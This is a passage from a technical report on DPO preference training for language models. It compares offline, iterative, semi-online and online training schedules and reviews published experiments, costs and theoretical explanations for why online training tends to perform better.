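The SFT stage before DPO can use fairly little data. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained SFT models on 1% to 100% of about 208,000 dialogues and then applied each loss. With 10% of the dialogues, the methods reached at least 95% of their full-set scores. Below about 5%, DPO and IPO generally held up better than the rest.

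The pairs should ideally come from the SFT model, which then also serves as the reference model. If a public dataset was written by other models, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the chosen responses and using the result as the reference, so that the stored responses are at least reasonably likely under it. The refusal experiment showed that a developer's own model, if it already behaves fairly well, often writes two responses of the same kind. It is therefore worth sampling more than two responses per prompt and keeping a pair only if the responses clearly differ in the quality the training is meant to change.

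Each new release of the SFT model may also write less like the stored responses. The model then learns less from the pairs, even if their labels are still correct, and eventually it is better to have the current model write new responses.

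## Refreshing the comparisons during training

A developer who has the current model write new responses must also decide how often to do so. The program that generates responses usually runs on its own copy of the policy's weights, which stays the same until the developer synchronises it with the policy being trained. Let $s$ be the number of training updates between synchronisations. At $s = 1$, the latest policy writes every batch and training is fully online. If the only synchronisation happens before the first update, $s$ is in effect infinite and training is offline. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) call periodic synchronisation between these extremes "semi-online" in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*.

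The age of the responses depends on both the synchronisation interval and the delay between generating a batch and training on it, which *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes as a second setting. Synchronising every four updates without a delay gives batches that are 0, 1, 2 and 3 updates old, in a repeating cycle. Synchronising after every update with a delay of four gives batches that are always four updates old.

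### Iterative DPO

Iterative DPO sits near the offline end of this scale, with only a few synchronisations in a whole run. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Train a preference model on an existing set of preference pairs.
2. Sample $K$ responses to each prompt from the current policy.
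3. Use the preference model to pick the best response as chosen and the worst as rejected.
4. Run DPO on the new pairs.
5. Return to step 2 with the updated policy, until $T$ rounds are complete.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the preference model is a reward model, so iterative DPO brings back the separate reward model that DPO had removed, though it still needs no value model. Each round typically uses a different $1/T$ of the prompts.

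Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. They used a larger reward model as the ground truth for both labels and evaluation. The policy won 53% of comparisons against the SFT model after the first round, 78% after the second and 84% after the third, while offline DPO won 79%. The low win rate after the first round is unsurprising if that round covered only a third of the prompts. The full procedure took 2.67 hours, compared with 0.92 hours for offline DPO.

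The developer also has to decide whether to keep the original reference model or replace it with the latest policy at each round. Replacing it weakens the KL penalty more than it might appear. If every round reached its exact optimum and the reward stayed the same, the first round would multiply the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and the second would multiply the result by the same factor again. After $T$ rounds,

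$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{T\, r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

which is the optimum for a single round with $\beta / T$. In the earlier example with two possible answers, one round would bring answer A from 10% to 69%, and a second round with a new reference would bring it to 98%. With the original reference, the optimum would stay at 69% however many rounds there were.

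### Online DPO

Online DPO reduces $s$ to 1. Guo and colleagues introduced the version with an AI judge, training PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, with the much larger PaLM 2-L as the judge. PaLM 2-L compared each fresh pair in both orders, because a language model may favour whichever response comes first. The DPO update treats the responses as fixed, even though changing the weights also changes which responses the policy will write.

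Human raters compared the result with offline DPO on three tasks:

| Task | Online DPO wins | Ties | Offline DPO wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| Helpfulness | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| Harmlessness | 60% | 36% | 4% |

Another AI judged the summaries. Offline DPO's win rate against the SFT model dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising. IPO and SLiC improved by similar amounts when Guo and colleagues trained with them online, so the gain did not depend on the DPO loss.

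However, the offline runs learned from human labels and the online runs from PaLM 2-L's, so the runs differed in their judge as well as in how fresh their responses were. In another experiment on the summary task, fresh responses did not make up for a weak training judge. Online DPO won only 36% of comparisons against offline DPO when its training judge was PaLM 2-XS, the same size as the policy. It won 47% with the medium-sized PaLM 2-S and 82% with PaLM 2-L. An AI judge decided these comparisons too, but human ratings also put online DPO with the smallest training judge level with offline DPO.

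Developers can change what a prompted judge prefers by rewriting its prompt. Asking PaLM 2-L to prefer answers that were "helpful and very short" cut the average length of the trained model's answers from about 120 tokens to 40. The answers also became less helpful, though raters still scored them slightly above the SFT model's.

A reward model can judge the fresh pairs instead. In the version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the policy writes $K$ responses at every step, and the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest form the pair. *Direct Advantage Regression* criticises online AI feedback for reducing the judge's assessment to a binary choice and for using losses designed for fixed data without adapting them.

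### How often is often enough?

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta varied $s$ while keeping most other things the same. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, and used two kinds of task.

The task with verifiable answers used problems from NuminaMath, a large public collection, and a program that checks whether two expressions are mathematically equal. Each DPO pair consisted of a random correct solution and a random incorrect one. The task without verifiable answers used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT. Athene-RM-8B, an open reward model, scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed the pair. The offline runs used responses that the starting model wrote before training.

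The first three columns of results show accuracy on mathematics tests, and the last two show AI judges' scores on chat benchmarks. The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for response length.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
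| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, $s = 1$ | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, refreshing the responses every 100 updates gave nearly all the benefit of online training. The differences among the semi-online and online runs were mostly within the standard errors, which were over 1 point on Math500 and about 5 on AMC23. Offline DPO improved on the starting model by only about half as much as online DPO did.

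The chat results are less consistent. At $s = 10$, semi-online DPO closed 95% of the gap between offline and online DPO on AlpacaEval but only 39% on ArenaHard. The ArenaHard figure used GPT-4o as the judge. With an older GPT-4 model as the judge, semi-online and online DPO were less than two points apart. At $s = 5$, semi-online DPO closed at least 85% of the gap on both benchmarks. Online DPO and GRPO each scored higher on one benchmark, so neither was clearly better.

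The chat comparison probably put offline DPO at a disadvantage. With 1,000 prompts and 32 per update, a run of 1,500 updates goes through the prompts 48 times. The online runs had new responses on every pass, while the offline run reused the same pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues selected the best checkpoint from each run, which limits the harm from this repetition, but a larger fixed dataset might have narrowed the gap. They also tested only one starting model.

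Training was not always stable. On the chat prompts, $s = 100$ was too unstable to use with the settings tested, and it would have meant more than three passes between synchronisations anyway. On mathematics, responses in the online runs became very short and accuracy fell unless the reference model was updated along with the generator. Short solutions were more often correct at the start of training, so the policy may have learned to favour brevity itself.

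DPO runs also sometimes diverged suddenly. Raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser, made this less common. Adam divides its steps by the recent size of the gradients, so it can turn noise into full-sized steps when the gradients are close to zero. A larger epsilon keeps those steps small.

Adding the SFT loss on the chosen response, which guards against likelihood displacement, did not help in the mathematics runs, where the chosen responses had lost little probability to begin with. Pairing every correct solution with every incorrect one worked no better than using one random pair. Combining that loss with GRPO's did not help either.

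Training on chat or mathematics alone transferred poorly to the other. Online DPO on chat alone lowered Math500 from 47.4 to 35.0, while mathematics alone raised ArenaHard only from 27.8 to 34.9. Mixing both kinds of prompt in one run gave 57.3 on Math500 and 57.1 on ArenaHard. That run used 50,000 chat prompts instead of 1,000, so the high ArenaHard score may come as much from the extra data as from the mixture.

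### Results from other groups

Recent work still finds a gap between offline and online training. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, trained Llama3-8B-Instruct with DPO, KTO and GRPO, using either fixed responses from other models (offline) or fresh ones from the policy (online). The same reward model scored both sets. The online versions' win rates were 1.3 to 1.6 times those of the offline versions.

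Evidence on how far $s$ can rise is more mixed. In a mathematics experiment with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh had GRPO sample responses only once every 64 updates, drawing 64 times as many each time. Accuracy was significantly lower than with sampling at every update. They eliminated this drop by regularly updating the model in the denominator of GRPO's probability ratio and clipping the ratios before using them in the loss. On the chat task, the same two changes even made training on fixed responses work as well as training on fresh ones, provided the starting model already gave the fixed responses a reasonable probability.

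In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) tested much longer gaps between refreshes. They trained five models on mathematics for 4,096 updates each, generating new responses either every 4 updates or every 1,024, which is only four times in the whole run. With the longer gap, plain GRPO's average accuracy was 4 to 9 percentage points lower. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it fell from 47.3% to 41.8%.

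Part of the problem was PPO-style clipping. As the policy moved away from the one that generated the responses, more tokens had probability ratios outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2 and stopped contributing to the updates. Widening the range to between 0 and 5 restored fast learning at first, but then training collapsed. Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to responses with below-average rewards. If training has made the third token of such a response almost impossible, the current policy would practically never reach the fourth, but GRPO uses only the fourth token's own ratio and may still make a large update for it.

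Their remedy is to drop a below-average response once the probability of any of its tokens falls below a tiny fraction, such as a ten-thousandth, of its original value. With this rule and the wider range, refreshing every 1,024 updates matched or beat ordinary GRPO on four of the five models and took about a third less time on average. On the fifth, Qwen3-8B, it scored 2 points lower but cut training from 58 hours to 26. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy was 47.3% when refreshing every 512 updates and 48.0% at 1,024, then declined slightly to 46.1% at 2,048 and 45.7% when all responses came from the starting model.

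These figures somewhat overstate performance because Tian and colleagues report the checkpoint that scored best on the test problems, which can hide a collapse late in training. The evidence is also all from mathematics, except for one coding run that reached similar accuracy in less than half the time.

They also tried an asynchronous version, in which half of the GPUs generate responses while the other half train. With responses up to 4 updates old, the training GPUs spent 24% of their time waiting. Allowing a lag of up to 1,024 updates cut this to 0.6%, and accuracy barely changed, at 47.7% compared with 47.9%.

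Semi-online DPO is also used in other fields. *SVSR* (2026) uses it to train models that reason about images and text. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) uses it to design proteins, and cites Lanchantin and colleagues as the reason for not training fully online. These uses show that the method is practical, but they do not replicate Lanchantin and colleagues' comparison.

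### What 10,000 prompts cost

The table shows how many responses each schedule requires, assuming 10,000 prompts and 64 prompts per update. A reward model scores each response once, so the number of judgements equals the number of responses.

| Schedule | Responses generated and judged | Pairs used for training | Times generation starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, two responses per prompt | 20,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
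| Three rounds, $K = 8$, a third of the prompts in each | 80,000 | 10,000 | 3 |
| Three rounds, $K = 8$, all prompts in each | 240,000 | 30,000 | 3 |
| Fully online, $K = 8$, two passes | 160,000 | 20,000 | 313 |
| Semi-online with $s = 10$, $K = 8$, two passes | 160,000 | 20,000 | 32 |

Offline training requires no response generation if the developer downloads a public preference dataset. Two passes of fully online training generate a third fewer responses than three iterative rounds over all the prompts. Online training is still inefficient because it keeps switching between training and generation. It stops 313 times to generate 512 responses each time, whereas each iterative round generates 80,000 in a single batch, which keeps the hardware busy and can run on other machines. Semi-online training generates as many responses as online training but switches 90% less often.

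The number of judgements can rise sharply if a language model compares responses in pairs instead of scoring each one. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so judging each pair in both orders takes 56 comparisons per prompt. Two online passes would then need 1.12 million judgements instead of 160,000. With $K = 2$, they would need only 40,000, which may be why Guo and colleagues sampled two responses.

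### When new comparisons make the model worse

Fresh responses help only if they are judged well. In iterative DPO, a preference model trained on the original pairs judges a policy that moves further away from them each round. Guo and colleagues tested this by running online DPO with a frozen reward model as the judge instead of PaLM 2-L. The resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons against the one trained with PaLM 2-L. They attribute this to the reward model not keeping up with the changing responses. The reward model may also have lost some accuracy because it learned its preferences from AI labels. PaLM 2-L's weights were frozen too, so its advantage was probably that its judgement did not depend on one narrow set of comparisons.

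Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of training the preference model on bad labels. With 30% of the original labels flipped, iterative DPO still performed about as well as offline DPO. With 45% flipped, offline DPO won 52% of comparisons against the SFT model, so it had learned almost nothing. Iterative DPO won 24% after the first round, 19% after the second and 17% after the third. Random errors in a fixed dataset largely cancel out across pairs. But a preference model trained on them may learn an accidental pattern and apply it to every new pair, so the errors all push the policy in the same direction.

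Choosing the best and worst of $K$ responses amplifies reward-model error when the responses are too alike. Suppose eight responses are equally good and their reward-model scores differ only by random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest and lowest scores will still be about 2.8 apart on average, which corresponds to a 94% preference under the Bradley–Terry model. DPO keeps only the label of which response scored higher, so it trains on this pair exactly as it would on a pair that really differed in quality.

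With checkable answers, DPO has the same problem with ties as GRPO. If the solutions sampled for a prompt are all right or all wrong, they give no pair, and Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip roughly half of their mathematics prompts for this reason. Ties among correct solutions become more common as the policy improves. At 98% accuracy, all eight solutions to a problem are correct 85% of the time. Lanchantin and colleagues also found that the policy's choice of next token became much less varied during online training on mathematics, and that adding a term to the loss to preserve variety did not reliably prevent this. The protein designers sample at a higher temperature during training than in evaluation, which makes unlikely choices more common. A developer can also add harder prompts, or discard pairs whose scores differ too little to be informative.

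The riskiest arrangement is a policy that judges its own responses. It is cheap, and it can work because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one, but the judge shares the policy's mistakes. Suppose the policy gives the same false date in 70% of its answers and the correct date in the rest. Two sampled answers will disagree 42% of the time, and the policy will prefer the wrong one because it makes the same error when judging. If training raises the error rate to 90%, two answers will disagree only 18% of the time, so the mistake becomes more common but comes up for comparison less often. Even a perfect judge introduced then would have fewer pairs for correcting it. For facts like this, the developer needs a source of judgement outside the policy, such as a reference answer, a search tool or a person who knows the date.

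## Choosing between online and offline training

In most published comparisons of the two, offline training does worse than online training, although a simple argument suggests it should do at least as well. Suppose a developer has 10,000 human comparisons and cannot afford more. She could run DPO on them directly, or she could train a reward model on them, use it to score responses that her current model writes, and train on those scores. The second, online route takes more compute and collects no new human judgements. The data processing inequality, from information theory, implies that a reward model can lose some of the information the comparisons contain about people's preferences but cannot add to it. A reward model does bring knowledge from pretraining, but so does the policy if both start from the same SFT model.

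### When both routes end at the same policy

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that under ideal conditions the two routes give exactly the same policy. The proof builds on DPO's implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Suppose the reward models on offer are exactly the functions that some policy can express in this form. Fitting a reward model and running DPO then minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so the best reward model is

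$$\hat{r}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The online stage looks for the policy that maximises this reward minus the KL penalty. By the formula behind DPO, that policy is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\hat{r}(x,y)/\beta\big) = \pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x)$$

In the earlier example with two answers, DPO raises the probability of answer A from 10% to 69%. The matching reward model scores A 0.3 above B, and optimising that reward with $\beta = 0.1$ produces the same increase.

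The result holds for any number of comparisons, however few responses they cover. It requires that reward models and policies can express the same functions, that both stages find the exact optimum, that this optimum is unique, and that the network can represent the ideal policy. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. The theorem is useful because any gap between the two routes must come from at least one of these conditions failing.

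Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for SPIN, a method that runs online DPO with a human demonstration as the chosen response and the policy's own response as the rejected one. With a linear loss, SPIN's average update is the same as SFT's. The contribution from the policy's own samples averages to zero because probabilities sum to one, so the policy cannot make all its responses less probable at once. Generating responses therefore doesn't help in this case unless something judges which of them are better.

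### Policies that DPO allows and PPO does not

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, prove a result that seems to contradict the equivalence. They show that every policy PPO can reach by exactly optimising a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss cannot be reached this way. Their counter-example has three possible answers and one preference pair, in which people chose answer 1 over answer 2.

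| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| PPO's policy | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If the policy gives answers 1 and 2 the probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. This loss is at its minimum whenever $b = 0$ and $a > 0$, even if the rest of the probability goes to answer 3. PPO cannot choose answer 3 because its reference probability is zero, which makes the KL penalty infinite.

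The two theorems are compatible, since Swamy and colleagues assume a unique optimum and this example has many. The example also depends on the reference model giving answer 3 a probability of exactly zero, which language models do not do. If the reference model gave answer 3 a probability of 1% and answer 2 the other 49%, the single pair would not constrain the reward model's score for answer 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, a score 0.61 above answer 1's would make PPO's exact optimum give answer 3 about nine times the probability of answer 1. PPO's protection in practice therefore depends on how the reward model scores unfamiliar answers and on the strength of the KL penalty.

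Xu and colleagues tested this with eight prompts and eight possible answers to each. DPO raised the probability of one answer from 11% to 23%, although no preference pair contained it. The reward model also scored some answers missing from the pairs too highly, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

They then trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. The helpfulness scores in the table come from a model that the dataset's creators trained. A score of zero matches the level of the creators' own assistant.

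| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
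| PPO from the general SFT model | 99.5% | +1.69 |

Much of DPO's shortfall came from the data. Extra SFT, which made the stored responses more probable under the starting model, raised the share of safe responses by 16 percentage points without changing the DPO loss. Iterative DPO produced a model as safe as PPO's but less helpful.

In ordinary dialogue, PPO did modestly better than DPO. GPT-4 rated PPO's answers better than DPO's in 42% of comparisons and worse in 30%, with the rest tied. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% of comparisons and lost 28%.

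The largest gap appeared in competitive programming. On CodeContests, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, and ten of these were run on the hidden tests. Code Llama 34B solved 15.2% of the test problems after SFT, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after DPO, which left it writing meaningless fragments. The zero probably means that this particular run broke the model, because DPO performed about as well as GRPO in the semi-online runs on mathematics, also a checkable task.

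PPO also needed a lot of tuning. On the easiest problems in APPS, another programming benchmark, the 34-billion-parameter model scored 38.6% after SFT but only 18.0% after PPO with a basic setup. Normalising the advantages brought the score back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model towards the policy raised it to 44.4%. At 7 billion parameters, even tuned PPO did not beat SFT. A team that runs PPO with default settings could easily conclude that DPO is better.

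### The same loss with old and new responses

Comparing PPO with DPO changes the loss and the source of responses together. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, by Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, removes that problem by using the IPO loss in both arms. The experiment followed the gold-and-proxy design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used for over-optimisation:

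1. Train a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters on human comparisons, and let it relabel the dataset in place of people.
2. For the offline arm, train a policy with 770 million parameters on the relabelled pairs.
3. For the online arm, train a preference model of the same size on the same pairs, and use it to judge new pairs that the policy writes during training.
4. Plot each policy's win rate, according to the golden model, against its KL divergence from the SFT model.

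Plotting results against KL divergence shows whether one arm wins only because it moved further from the SFT model. The opponent in every comparison was a policy trained online against the golden model itself. The researchers tried three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and two training lengths for the offline arm, but only one configuration for the online arm.

In both arms, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy diverged from the SFT model. The online arm generally did better at the same divergence, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The difference was large for summarising Reddit posts and for Anthropic's helpfulness data, and smaller for Anthropic's harmlessness data and for Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes comparing chatbots.

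Tang and colleagues then changed the offline data to find out what it lacked.

| Pairs used for offline training | Result |
|---|---|
| Every pair from an online run, in the original order | Same as online training, as expected |
| The same pairs in random order | Little better than the original dataset, except on Chatbot Arena |
| Two responses from the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the SFT model |
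| One from an early online policy, one from the finished one | No clear gain over pairs from the finished policy alone |
| One from the SFT model, one from an early online policy | About as good as the original dataset |

The shuffled run is the most revealing because it used exactly the same responses and judgements as the online run and differed only in when the policy learned from them. A little shuffling didn't hurt performance, which fits the success of semi-online training, but a lot of shuffling lowered it sharply.

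The finished policy's responses were much better than those in the original dataset, so their failure is more surprising. One explanation is that the SFT model rarely writes anything like them. If the model writes rambling summaries and both stored responses are concise, it learns which concise summary is better but not that concise summaries are better than rambling ones. Pairs in which at least one response came from the SFT model worked better.

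Offline training did succeed at its own objective, ranking pairs of responses. The offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while the online policies ranked fewer than 50% correctly but wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy had little relation to win rate. A developer who picks a DPO checkpoint by its accuracy on the dataset's pairs may therefore pick one that writes poor responses.

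The order of the data mattered less in some settings. When the researchers replaced IPO with plain SFT on the better response of each pair, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. When they enlarged the policy to 3 and then 11 billion parameters, shuffled data came much closer to online training on two of the three tasks tested. The gap between training on the original dataset and online training shrank too, but more slowly.

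These are old, small models from the T5 family, and the golden judge is also a T5 model. The evaluation prompts came from the training set, so the study doesn't measure performance on new prompts. It also compares policies at equal KL divergence, without adjusting for the extra compute that online training used. On the other hand, its SFT stage trained on both responses in every pair, which made the stored responses unusually familiar to the policy. Offline training could be at a larger disadvantage with a public dataset written by other models.

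### Rival explanations for the gap

Tang and colleagues attribute the gap between online and offline training to on-policy sampling. Tajwar and colleagues argue similarly in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) that sampling helps most when the responses the reward model rates highest lie outside the dataset. Suppose the stored summaries have 50 to 100 words and the reward model has learned that shorter is better. An online policy can generate a 20-word summary and have it scored, but an offline policy gets no feedback on summaries that short. Swamy and colleagues object that this explanation assumes reward models extrapolate better than policies do. Over-optimisation shows that reward models also extrapolate badly, and it is unclear why a reward model and a policy with the same starting weights and data should extrapolate differently.

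Song and colleagues (2024) put the emphasis on coverage, meaning how much of the space of possible responses the dataset contains. They prove that DPO and IPO need broader coverage than online training because they cannot otherwise keep the policy near the reference model. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, show where the restraint fails. Write $\rho = h_w - h_l$ for the difference between the two log-ratios in a pair, and $f$ for the loss function. Near the start of training,

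$$f(\beta\rho) \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta\rho + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0)\,\beta^2\rho^2$$

The term in $\rho$ raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the term in $\rho^2$ regularizes the policy. If the current policy generated both responses, the average gradient of the squared term points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL penalty. With responses from the reference model, this holds only while the policy is close to that model. When the policy is further away, the squared term can even shift probability towards responses outside the dataset.

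Nguyen and colleagues address this with importance weighting, which multiplies each pair's loss by the probability ratios of both responses, up to a cap. For a pair with log-ratios of −2 and −10, the weight is $e^{-12}$, or about 0.000006, so a pair that the policy would almost never write has almost no effect on training. They report less over-optimisation, especially with a small $\beta$. However, reweighting cannot add judgements on responses missing from the dataset, and their proof assumes that the policy and the reference model can write the same responses.

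Swamy and colleagues doubt that coverage fully explains the gap between online and offline training. They point out that adding a KL penalty to DPO, measured on the policy's own samples, narrows the gap but doesn't close it, and that SimPO performs well without a reference model. They also stress that their online and offline runs used the same regulariser. This last objection is weak, because Nguyen and colleagues argue that the same formula restrains the policy differently on old and new responses.

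Coverage matters most clearly when people judge the new responses. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) compares guarantees for online and offline training. The offline guarantee weakens when the dataset covers the best policy poorly. The online guarantee depends on the complexity of the set of possible policies, provided that training actively explores. But the online setting collects a human label in every round, so an advantage over offline training would be unsurprising given the new information.

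### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues propose that the reward model helps because judging a response is often simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, judging a path only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy has to choose the right turn at every junction. Online training first learns a simple reward function and then searches only the policies that are optimal for some such function, while DPO searches all policies. Online training therefore has the easier learning problem if simple reward functions take fewer comparisons to learn.

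They tested this on Reddit summaries with Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The reward model and the policy started from the same SFT model and learned from the same human comparisons. Their "online DPO" was a single round of what this report calls iterative DPO, with 25 summaries per post.

With the same number of updates, the online runs had win rates 10 to 12 percentage points higher than offline DPO, as judged by GPT-4o. The gap stayed about the same when both used only a fraction of the human comparisons. A round of online training also improved a finished DPO model, with no new human data. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online stage added almost nothing, so the number of generated pairs probably doesn't explain the online runs' advantage.

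Several results fit the idea that judging summaries is easier than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one of the policy's size, and a much larger one did no better. Separate reward models also predicted held-out human preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit reward.

If the hypothesis is right, online training should lose its advantage where judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. In the first, they cut the summaries to two words, and the advantage shrank to at most about one percentage point. In the second, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows it could copy it out. In this case, a round of online training gave no improvement, although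 another pass of offline DPO gave a small one.

Both predictions came true, which is good evidence, but other explanations fit the same results. Two-word summaries leave little room for any method to improve. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model has access to the post but not the hidden reference, so its scores are probably inaccurate. If online training needs an accurate reward model, for whatever reason, it should fail on that test.

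### What a separate preference model adds

Zhang and colleagues also credit the separate preference model, but they try to use it without generating new responses. In their controlled tests, it estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than DPO's implicit reward model and was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 responses. They suggest that its simplicity helps. For Pythia 2.8B, its scoring layer has about 2,600 parameters, while the policy's output layer has roughly 130 million. DPO's implicit reward model was also able to memorise randomly assigned preference labels, which the separate model could not do.

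Their method, DP3O, trains a preference model on the stored pairs and then uses its probabilities as softer labels for the same pairs. DPO always aims at a 100% preference for the chosen response. DP3O aims at

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{p}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the preference model's probability that the chosen response is better, and $\alpha$ sets how far to trust the original label. If $\hat{p}$ is 0.6 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the target is 80%. A policy that already implies 90% is overconfident, so DP3O narrows the margin while DPO would keep widening it.

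The table shows win rates averaged over two opponents, the SFT model and the dataset's own chosen responses.

| Method | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO with 42% less training time. DP3O does save that time, but in this test it closed only half of the gap to iterative DPO. Better labels on old responses therefore explain part of iterative DPO's advantage, and new responses probably explain much of the rest.

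That split conflicts with any explanation that relies on the preference model alone. So does Tang and colleagues' shuffled run, which still fell short even though all its labels came from a separate preference model. Swamy and colleagues found similar evidence. When they built the offline dataset from the SFT model's own summaries, labelled by GPT-4o, a round of online DPO from that SFT model lost its usual advantage over offline DPO. However, a round starting from the finished DPO model still helped, and by then the stored responses no longer matched the policy.

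An experiment that could separate the explanations would vary the responses and the judge independently. Zhang and colleagues have already filled three of the four cells:

| | Judge: DPO's implicit reward | Judge: a separate preference model |
|---|---|---|
| **Stored responses** | DP3O with an implicit teacher, which did worse | DP3O |
| **New responses** | Missing | Iterative DPO |

In the missing run, a finished DPO model would write new responses and label them with its own implicit reward. The result should come close to iterative DPO if new responses matter most, and stay near the top left cell if the separate judge matters most. Swamy and colleagues tested something similar without training. Choosing among a DPO model's summaries by its implicit reward improved them, but choosing by a separate reward model improved them more, so both factors seem to contribute. The full experiment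 should use equal numbers of pairs and several model sizes, because Tang and colleagues found that the order of the data mattered less for larger policies.

### How much the data matters beside the algorithm

Better preference data can matter more than the choice between online and offline training. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts separately. Better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. Switching from offline DPO to online PPO improved mathematics by up to 2.5% and general performance by up to 1.2%. Larger reward models improved mathematics by up to 5% but had little effect elsewhere.

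These are the largest gains in each category. The 8% for data depends on how bad the worst dataset was, so a developer who already has good comparisons cannot expect to gain as much. The ranking is still consistent with the SafeRLHF runs, in which extra SFT and removing some pairs greatly changed DPO's results. Cleaning the pairs takes little work compared with building an online system, so it makes sense to do it first.

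### Does on-policy training forget less?

Training on a new task can damage older abilities. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that online reinforcement learning preserved more of these abilities than SFT when both performed similarly on the new task. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, measured on the new task.

A small example shows why on-policy training tends to stay closer to the starting model. Suppose that model gives correct answer A 40% of the time, correct answer B 10% and wrong answers 50%. Reinforcing whatever is correct could bring it to 80% A and 20% B, a KL divergence of 0.69 from the starting model. SFT on demonstrations that all use B would bring it to 100% B, a divergence of 2.30. Both trained models are always right, but the SFT model has changed far more. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen and colleagues,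 2025) also traces the benefit to on-policy data rather than the KL penalty, and reports that roughly on-policy data can be enough.

Both papers compare online training with SFT, so they give only indirect evidence about DPO on stored pairs. Zhang and colleagues report that offline DPO on UltraFeedback lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 28.1% to 21.8% for Mistral 7B and from 46.3% to 38.7% for Llama-3-8B. There was no online run for comparison on that benchmark. Online training does not prevent such losses, since online DPO on chat prompts alone also badly reduced mathematics performance in the semi-online experiments. With either method, developers should test the abilities they want to keep and include prompts for them in the training mix.

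### What favours each choice

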